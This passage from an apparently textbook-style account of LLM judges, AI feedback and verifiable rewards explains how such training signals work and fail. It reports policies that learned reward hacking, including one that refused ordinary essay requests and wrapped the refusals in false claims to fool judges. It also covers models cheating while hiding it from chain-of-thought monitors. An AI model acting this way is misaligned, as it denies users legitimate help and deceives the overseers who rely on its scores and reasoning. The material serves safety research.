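| After one round | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| After two rounds | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The policy becomes more confident in whatever it already favoured. This helps if its most probable answer is usually right, but reinforces the mistake if that answer is wrong. The process uses no information from outside the model.

Recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one, so a model used as a labeller may reject a response that it was quite likely to produce itself. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the labeller for helpful dialogue was an exact copy of the initial policy, and it scored responses directly. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the original 66% of the time, so the model could clearly make some useful judgements that its answers didn't yet reflect. But an overall win rate can't rule out inherited bias, because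 a policy can become more helpful in general and still repeat a mistake that it shares with its labeller.

### What written principles make visible

Bai and colleagues respond to worries about AI supervision by arguing that written principles make the goals of training easier to inspect. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and work out what they jointly reward. A list of 16 principles is short enough to read in full, so people can object to one and suggest a replacement. The team admits that it chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and says that a wider group of people should develop them in future.

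This is an advantage, but the principles are only part of the standard. To apply the one about a wise and ethical person, a labeller has to rely on what it learned in pretraining about how such a person would behave, so two models could read the same sentence and prefer different responses. Reading the constitution can reveal a bad principle, but it doesn't show how a labeller will apply the principles. That requires checking a sample of labels, preferably with people or models that don't share the labeller's training.

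Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution, though the current version is much more than a list of rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. They call it the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to it. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's accompanying post from January, explains that Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to produce training data for future versions, including example conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values and rankings of possible responses, so a related model still supplies some of the preferences.

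The new document explains its reasoning at length and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Askell and colleagues argue that judgement adapts better to unanticipated situations, but they accept that it is somewhat less predictable and transparent. Outsiders can read what Anthropic wants from Claude, but a standard based on judgement makes it harder to predict which of two responses Claude will rank higher.

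## Language models as judges

An AI judge is a language model that assesses responses by following written instructions. It can supply the reward during reinforcement learning, as when Lee and colleagues used one to score each new response directly.

In ordinary RLAIF, the labeller finishes labelling before the policy starts training. A judge instead evaluates every response the policy writes during training, so the judge's mistakes directly affect what the policy learns.

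A scalar reward model, the usual kind, turns a response into a single number in one step. Its standard is stored in its weights, so changing that standard takes new preference data. Part of a judge's standard is in its written instructions, which a developer can edit. A judge can also write out its reasoning before it scores. For example, it might calculate 17 × 24 before grading an answer of 418, or point out a word in the moon-landing explanation that a six-year-old wouldn't know.

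Language-model judges and reward models overlap. A judge that outputs only a score works much like a scalar reward model. The term "generative reward model" often means a language model trained to judge, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses it for any language model acting as a judge. According to the textbook, these judges tend to score below conventional reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Weng and colleagues' system, which relies partly on a language model's judgements, suggests that the gap has narrowed.

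### Scoring one response or comparing two

A pointwise judge reads one response and gives it a score. A pairwise judge reads two and picks the better one.

A pointwise judge that scores in whole numbers can give all eight responses in a group a 7, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided most such ties in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, as Lee and colleagues had done. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.4, while a response with those probabilities reversed gets 7.6.

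A pairwise judge gives no score, so Liu and colleagues used each response's share of wins against the rest of its group:

reward = number of wins / (number of responses − 1)

If the judge ranks four responses B, D, A, C, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. When every comparison has one winner, the average is always one half, however good the group is. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so this doesn't harm the update, but the reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues instead tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with a fixed set from GPT-4o.

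Pairwise judging gets expensive as groups grow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

| Responses to each prompt | Pointwise judgements | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

With groups of eight responses, training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they ran only a small pairwise experiment. Comparing each response with one fixed answer requires only eight comparisons, but if all eight responses beat that answer, they get the same reward.

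Judges need more compute when they write out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues' most thorough 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, or nearly 8,000 for a group of eight. They used as many GPUs for the judge as for training the policy.

### GPT-4 and human judges in 2023

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did much to develop the idea that a language model could stand in for human judges. They wrote a set of 80 two-part questions called MT-Bench and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 compared the answers, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students.

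GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude about a third of the votes, because they leave out ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those votes included and GPT-4's reversals counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans. Random choice among the three verdicts would give 33%.

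GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If every pair of answers divided people in the same proportion, such a judge would agree with an individual about 89% of the time.

When participants disagreed with GPT-4's judgement, the researchers showed them its explanation. The participants called the judgement reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation. The experiment can't show which.

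GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were similarly good to nearly 100% when one was much better. In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from the same policy, so they are often close in quality. During training, a judge therefore probably agrees with people less often than its average agreement rate suggests.

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers one at a time. If ties are left out, these scores agreed with people as often as GPT-4's direct comparisons did. With ties included, agreement fell to 60%, because scoring produced more ties than direct comparison. The researchers thought the scores might miss small differences between answers and might shift if the judge model changed.

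### Order, length and a judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asking three judges to compare the answers in both orders. To test for a bias towards length, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information.

| Judge in Zheng and colleagues | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
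|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |

The position test was deliberately hard because it compared two answers from the same model, which can be almost impossible to tell apart. But a consistent judge could have declared a tie, and reinforcement learning also produces comparisons between similar answers from one model. The standard MT-Bench instructions told the judge to ignore order and length, so telling it to do so was not enough.

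The evidence that judges favour their own writing was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues left the question open. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

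GPT-4 also made mistakes when grading math problems that it could solve. On ten problems, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, though it often copied an error from the answers it was judging. When the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3.

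Position bias persists in smaller judges. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured it in October 2026 on about 2,000 human preferences from HelpSteer3.

| Judge in Sun and colleagues, before further training | Right in the original order | Same verdict in both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 61.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.2% | 67.9% | 53.6% |

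Llama's accuracy was a modest 63.9%, and reversing the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 39% of pairs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two larger models from 2024, were right in both orders on 59.8% and 64.8% of pairs in JudgeBench, a harder test on which guessing would score 25%. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than either, so these figures may overstate the problem for developers who can use those models.

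The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders. Lee and colleagues averaged the two preferences, while Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same and otherwise declared a tie. Applied to Sun and colleagues' figures, Zheng and colleagues' rule leaves Llama with a verdict on 61% of pairs, and 74% of those verdicts are right. Qwen reaches a verdict on 68%, and 79% of those are right. The verdicts are fewer but more reliable, and they take twice as much computation. Putting the responses in random order takes no extra computation and removes the bias on average, but each comparison is still as unreliable as before.

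Bias towards longer answers is harder to correct. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images. They were more likely to change their verdict to favour a wordier version of the same answer than to change it when the order changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests adjusting scores for length, but a fixed adjustment also penalises longer answers that really are better.

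Judges in *MM-JudgeBias* also tended to score their own answers higher, which reordering can't fix. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes position bias as relatively easy to address by comparison. The obvious remedy for self-preference is a judge from another model family. In GRPO, though, this bias may matter less than it does on a leaderboard. If a judge adds half a point to everything the policy writes, the half point cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The bias affects training only if some responses in the group resemble the judge's style more than others do.

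A panel of different judges can also help. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several judges reduced the biases of individual ones.

### Training a judge on known verdicts

The simplest judge is an existing model given instructions. Developers can also train a judge, either through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to reproduce verdicts with or without the reasoning behind them, or through reinforcement learning, which lets it develop its own reasoning.

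This works because the judge's verdict is easy to check against a labeller's choice, even though the quality of a response is not easy to check. Suppose a labeller preferred the special-rocket answer to the Apollo answer. The judge is now the policy being trained, and it writes several assessments of the pair. An assessment that chooses the rocket answer gets a reward of 1, and one that chooses the Apollo answer gets 0. GRPO then makes the rewarded assessments more probable. DeepSeek-GRM and J1, judges developed at DeepSeek and Meta in 2025, learned to reason through reinforcement learning of this general kind.

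The weakness is that a judge with only two possible verdicts may pick the right response by guessing, whereas a model that reaches the right number at the end of a long calculation has probably reasoned correctly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges that chose the right response gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In mathematics, a right answer almost never came with invalid working.

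These rates depend on what counts as a flaw. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each critique by comparing it with a human-written critique of the same pair. They checked this method on just 49 hand-labelled examples, and it was right about 92% of the time. Asking Gemini directly whether a critique was sound gave the right answer 73% of the time.

They then added agreement with the human critique to the reward. A judgement in the wrong format gets −1 and a wrong verdict gets 0. A right verdict gets 1, plus a bonus λ if its critique makes mostly the same main points as the human one. Here is an invented group of four judgements on the moon-landing pair, with λ set to 0.5.

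| Judge's choice and reason | Reward for verdict only | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, because a child would understand it | 1 | +0.58 | 1.5 | +1.15 |
| Rocket, because the Apollo answer has a wrong date (it doesn't) | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Rocket, because it has fewer commas | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.23 |
| Apollo, because it has more detail | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |

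Training without the bonus reinforces the false claim about the date as strongly as the sensible reason, while the bonus gives the sensible reason most of the credit. Judges trained with the bonus chose the better response more often than judges trained on verdicts alone, and the advantage became steady after about 70 training steps. Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict this reward for response pairs that had no critique. They kept updating this model during training because the judge's writing changed.

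Sun and colleagues object that a sound reason may differ from the one a person happened to give. Their method uses language models, without a human critique, to check whether a judgement's claims are supported, whether it covers the differences that matter, and whether its reasons lead to its verdict. The team collected eight judgements from two models for each pair of responses. Even if all eight chose the right response, the best-argued and worst-argued judgements could form a preference pair. The team trained the judge with supervised fine-tuning and DPO instead of online reinforcement learning.

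Training on reasons also reduced position bias, although it did not target that bias. The share of pairs that Llama judged correctly in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0%, and Qwen's share rose from 53.6% to 62.9%. But some of Qwen's added consistency came from pairs it judged incorrectly in both orders, which rose from 14.3% to 18.5%.

The explanations also changed more reliably when the evidence did. Sun and colleagues altered an important point in one response from each of 1,000 pairs, then checked whether the judge's explanation reflected the change. For Llama, the share of explanations that did so rose from 64.5% to 88.9%. The researchers caution that a better explanation still might not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

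### Reasoning judges in a training run

Most studies test judges on finished responses, but Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested what happens when a policy trains against the judges. They borrowed a design from Gao and colleagues that treats a strong model's scores as the true standard. This model, the gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its scores, from 0 to 9, provided about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges.

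These smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, limited to 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score. GRPO then trained them further with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A score that is off by two points earns a reward of 0.95, and one that is off by nine points earns 0. Invalid output gets −1. This last stage mainly fixed the format, reducing the share of the judges' outputs that were malformed from 5–10% to less than 1%.

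Before fine-tuning, reasoning helped most of the models considerably. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges scored similarly. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, while the reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. On this evidence, a developer might reasonably choose the non-reasoning judge to save computation.

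The team then used the judges to train three policies that could already follow instructions with GRPO: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each run lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger proxies. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, but none prevented the reward hacking.

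Training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges looked far better. The policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which by the usual standard of such experiments meant that the problem was solved.

### High scores for bad answers

Liu and colleagues then read the policies' outputs. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was refusing ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and surrounding each refusal with false claims that led the judge to treat refusing as correct. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The sudden rise in gold scores probably came when the policies learned strategies like this.

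The researchers had already instructed the judge to give very low scores to text written to manipulate it, because they had seen such attempts in early experiments. Even after they rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, gpt-oss-120b failed to recognise it.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranking above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini and just below o3. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include software and mathematics questions, it scored only 39%. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark.

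A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge found a related strategy that worked on both parts.

| Llama 3.1 8B policy in Liu and colleagues | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| o3, for comparison | 92.4% | 86.8% |

These figures include the benchmark's correction for style. Without it, the pairwise policy won 99.2% and 97.2% of comparisons. Someone who looked only at the leaderboard might have believed that an 8-billion-parameter model had matched o3 by writing good answers.

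### What agreement could not predict

Agreement with the gold judge said little about what would happen in training. The next table includes several other judges that the team tried.

| Judge in Liu and colleagues | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.8 | low after an early peak |
| 14B non-reasoning, with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | low after an early peak |
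| 8B reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | low after an early peak |
| 8B reasoning, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 86.0 | better for some policies, but below the highest |
| 4B reasoning, imitated gold judge first | 85.9 | high |
| 8B reasoning, imitated gold judge first | 89.3 | high |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and one of the two that produced high gold scores had the lowest agreement in the table. One reason is that the agreement test used ordinary responses from a range of models. None came from a policy that had been rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes over a thousand training steps.

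Studies of agreement with people have the same limitation. GPT-4's 85% agreement in 2023 was measured on six chatbots that had not been trained to score well with it. That result supports using GPT-4 to compare those chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 would be a safe source of reward.

The reasoning judges may have led to high gold scores because they were harder to fool, so policies had to find strategies that also worked on stronger judges. Another possible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so whatever fools one tends to fool the other. Results from the judges trained with GRPO alone support the second explanation. Those judges also reasoned, but they weren't trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and policies that fooled them scored badly with the gold judge. Both explanations could be partly right, since the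 strategies also worked on GPT-4.1, whose reasoning the judges hadn't imitated.

The benefit of reasoning depended on the judge's size and how much it wrote before scoring. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse eventually, though less severely than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to more reward hacking than one that wrote about 200.

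The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct by definition, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model, so a high score couldn't show that an answer was good. The highest-scoring answers were refusals that anyone asking for an essay would have rejected. The researchers discovered this only by reading the outputs. The gold scores alone would have supported the opposite conclusion about reasoning judges.

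The experiment also doesn't show how people would have judged the policies before they came to rely on deception. Some of the early gains under either kind of judge may have been real improvements. The experiment used small policies, mostly without a KL penalty, so it doesn't show how often larger training runs go wrong this way.

Liu and colleagues recommend combining several judges and sets of instructions, and training judges on the deceptive outputs that policies learn to produce. Several judges would help most if they had different weaknesses. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, and the same policy fooled both. A person reading a small sample of outputs would probably have noticed the refusals within minutes. The convincing false answers that Wen and colleagues describe would be much harder to catch.

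### Why OpenAI hides reasoning from graders

Many current policies also reason in writing before they answer. Developers must decide whether the judge should read this chain of thought or only the answer and any actions the policy took.

OpenAI says it keeps the chain of thought from its graders, the language models that read a record of what the policy did and produce scores for the reward. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring.

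A monitor also reads what the policy writes, but it looks for signs of misbehaviour, and its findings don't feed into the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. That model is easier to monitor than one that intends to cheat but doesn't say so.

If a grader lowered the reward whenever a policy wrote about its cheating, the policy could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If the cheating itself is hard to detect, both changes raise the reward equally, and the second may be easier to learn. The developer would then see fewer suspicious statements without knowing whether the policy was cheating less.

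If the chain of thought is hidden from the grader, the grader will reward an answer that looks correct even when the chain of thought shows that the policy copied it from a file it shouldn't have opened. The developer has to catch the problem with a monitor and then fix the task, for example by removing the file.

Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI about whether models can control their own reasoning, had already described the company's ongoing commitment not to train directly on its most capable models' chains of thought. But OpenAI has not always kept that commitment. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes training in which graders read the reasoning by mistake. After analyzing those incidents, OpenAI was less worried about them, though it still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring less reliable.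 In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

Completely hiding the chain of thought from the grader might not prevent it from becoming misleading. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points to a concern that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer that the grader scores. An update that changes how the model writes its answers also changes the weights that produce its reasoning. If a judge rewards misleading answers, the habit could spread to the chain of thought.

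## Correctness as the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a verifier, which checks only whether a response is correct, rather than from a judge, which a persuasive response can sway. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its open model of the same name, introduced the term, although other researchers had already trained models this way on mathematics alone. The objective is the same as in RLHF, except that the verifier's result replaces the reward model's score. A correct response receives a fixed reward, which Tülu 3's developers set to 10 after pilot experiments, and an incorrect one receives 0.

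### Three uses of a benchmark

GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, has separate training and test problems. To compute rewards, Tülu 3's developers had the policy answer the 7,473 training problems and a program compare each answer with the key. They used the test problems only to measure the result.

Test problems can also leak into training, usually because pretraining data includes web pages that print them with their solutions. This is called contamination, and it means a high score may partly reflect memorization. Saying that a model "trained on GSM8K" could mean either that it trained on the training problems, as intended, or that the test problems leaked.

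Training and test data aren't always cleanly separated, even when nothing has leaked. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from Alibaba, acknowledge possible contamination because the training and test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, are so similar. Tülu 3 has a milder version of the problem. Its training included instructions with checkable constraints, drawn from the same list of constraint types as IFEval, the benchmark then used to measure how well it followed instructions. A better IFEval score is therefore weaker evidence that the model would follow a kind of constraint it wasn't trained on.

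### Checks written as programs

The simplest verifier compares the policy's final answer with an answer key. The policy has to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can extract it. A plain text comparison would reject 1/2 if the key had 0.5, so developers often use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out still gets the full reward. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a policy that guesses at random gets the reward a quarter of the time.

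For code, the verifier runs the program on a set of inputs and checks the outputs, which is called unit testing. Good tests take work to build. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes collecting 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that don't publish their tests. DeepSeek had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used submissions known to be correct to discard invalid tests, and kept the tests that submissions known to be faulty failed. Tests built this way catch the mistakes that earlier programmers made, but a policy may make different ones.

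Instruction checks are short programs that test whether a response obeyed a constraint, such as a minimum word count or a forbidden letter. A response can pass these checks and still be useless.

Proof checkers are much stricter. In Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a small program confirms that every step of a proof follows from the ones before it, so a policy can't earn the reward with a convincing but invalid argument. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems from these rewards. The weak point is translating the problem into Lean, since a correct proof of a mistranslated statement still passes. Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker, and DeepSeek left them out of R1's training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

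### Outcome and process reward models

A model can also learn to act as a verifier. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which also introduced GSM8K. They trained a model to predict whether a solution had reached the right answer, then used it to pick the best of 100 attempts. Researchers now call this an outcome reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the usual loss. With z as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and r as the model's predicted probability that the solution is correct,

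loss = −z log r − (1 − z) log(1 − r)

Suppose the model assigns an 80% chance of being correct to a solution to 17 × 24 that ends in 418. The correct answer is 408, so the loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.61. Each label records whether a single response is correct, so a score of 0.8 has a meaning on its own, unlike a score from a reward model trained on preferences.

A process reward model scores each step, and its loss sums the same expression over all the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to MATH problems. When they used reward models to choose among many attempts at each problem, a process reward model chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model.

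Labels for steps can record two different things, as this invented example shows.

| Step | Correct in itself | Continuations that reach 408 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | yes | 15 of 16 |
| 17 × 4 = 78 | no | 2 of 16 |
| 340 + 78 = 418 | yes | 1 of 16 |

The scores in the middle column require a person or a strong model to judge the steps. For the last column, a program has a language model finish the solution many times from each step and counts how often it gets the right answer. This is cheaper because it needs only the answer key, but it measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, so a valid step can score low if the solution was already unlikely to succeed.

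Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process reward models, which give feedback on every step, are better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions but no better as a reward during training. They suggest that too little training data leaves the process reward models' scores noisy. They also find that most reward models lose accuracy when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning changes, and a policy's reasoning changes a great deal during training.

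Judging answers should be easier for a language model that has the answer key, but it can still fail. In one experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. The policy learned to get high scores for wrong answers, and its real accuracy collapsed. Their gradient penalty prevented this. The judge was very small, and a stronger one would probably have been harder to fool.

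### Tülu 3's modest gains

Tülu 3 combined the GSM8K training problems with 7,500 from MATH and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. It started from models already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and used PPO to train them on the verifier's rewards.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
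| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were small, partly because the starting models were already good, and were mostly in the areas the verifiers covered. The developers also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward. The verifier alone did better on GSM8K, and the added score made the results noisier.

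Overoptimization occurred here too. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all the tests usually fell. This can happen even if the arithmetic verifier makes no mistakes, because it doesn't measure the policy's knowledge of history or its handling of dangerous requests, and training can damage those without lowering the reward. To deal with this, the developers tested saved versions every 40 to 100 steps and kept the best one.

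### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Two months later, DeepSeek reported much larger gains. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The policy earned the format reward by writing its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO updated its weights. Over 10,400 steps, the policy wrote about 5.3 million responses, and no human judged any of them.

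DeepSeek measured progress on AIME 2024, a contest for American high-school students whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Older accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% for a single attempt, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper. The current version describes a jump late in training, when the developers doubled the maximum response length, and this may explain the difference. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

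The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. R1-Zero increasingly went back over its steps and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. The reward covered only the final answer and the format, so these behaviors presumably spread because responses containing them were more often correct.

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because it had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation. Its later experience with R1 supports the first reason. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, it had trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for more than 10,000 steps.

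R1-Zero did poorly on things its reward didn't cover. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1 also had supervised training and rewards for readable, helpful answers. It was only slightly better on AIME, at 79.8%, but on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to general requests, it scored 87.6% to R1-Zero's 24.7%.

### How often a rewarded answer is wrong

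Verifiable rewards, often described as objective, are consistent but not necessarily accurate. A given program always gives the same answer the same reward, and no rater's taste affects it.

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the policy gets 20% of questions right. Out of 100 answers, 19 of the 20 right ones pass, and so do 4 of the 80 wrong ones. So 4 of the 23 rewarded answers, about 17%, are wrong. This proportion depends heavily on how often the policy is right.

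| Answers that are right | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 2% | 72% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 80% | 1.3% |

So on very hard questions, most of the answers this verifier rewards are wrong, even though the verifier looks accurate. This matters most if the developer uses the rewarded answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, because the policy will then imitate the wrong answers too.

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a surprising amount of error if the errors are random. With p as the share of right answers, the average reward is

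0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.90p

The policy can raise this expected reward only by raising p, so the errors make the slope 10% smaller but leave it positive. In general, the slope is the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones. As long as that difference is positive, training still improves the policy on average, though the errors slow it down.

But a program's errors are usually systematic, so it passes the same kind of wrong answer every time. Suppose the 5% that wrongly pass are all responses that list several numbers, which the answer-extraction program misreads. A policy that always wrote such lists would get an average reward of 1.00, while one that always answered correctly would get 0.95. The verifier's accuracy on the original answers is unchanged, but training now moves the policy away from correct answers.

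*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, also treats the structure of the errors as decisive. The policy's likelihood of producing the exploit matters too, because training can't reinforce a response the policy never writes. In work the review cites, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A verifier that works well with a weak policy could therefore fail with a more capable one.

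Format rewards can also mislead training in a simpler way. If all four responses to a hard question are wrong but two have the right format, their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update reinforces only format. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies focused too much on format under rule-based mathematics rewards, and their gradient penalty also reduced this problem.

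### Faulty tests in a software benchmark

Verifiers can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a good fix should pass. People screened the problems for fairness before the benchmark's release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the benchmark. The rate is probably much lower among the other 362 problems, which models failed less often.

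The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can make flawed tests more misleading. If a test requires a detail that the problem description omits, such as a particular function name, a model that has memorized the original fix will pass, while one that solves the problem independently will fail.

OpenAI audited these tests as an evaluation, but similar faults would also do harm if tests were used as a reward. If every response fails, GRPO gets no training signal. If one response happens to match an unstated detail that the tests require, training makes that response more likely and equally good fixes less likely.

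### Passing the tests without doing the task

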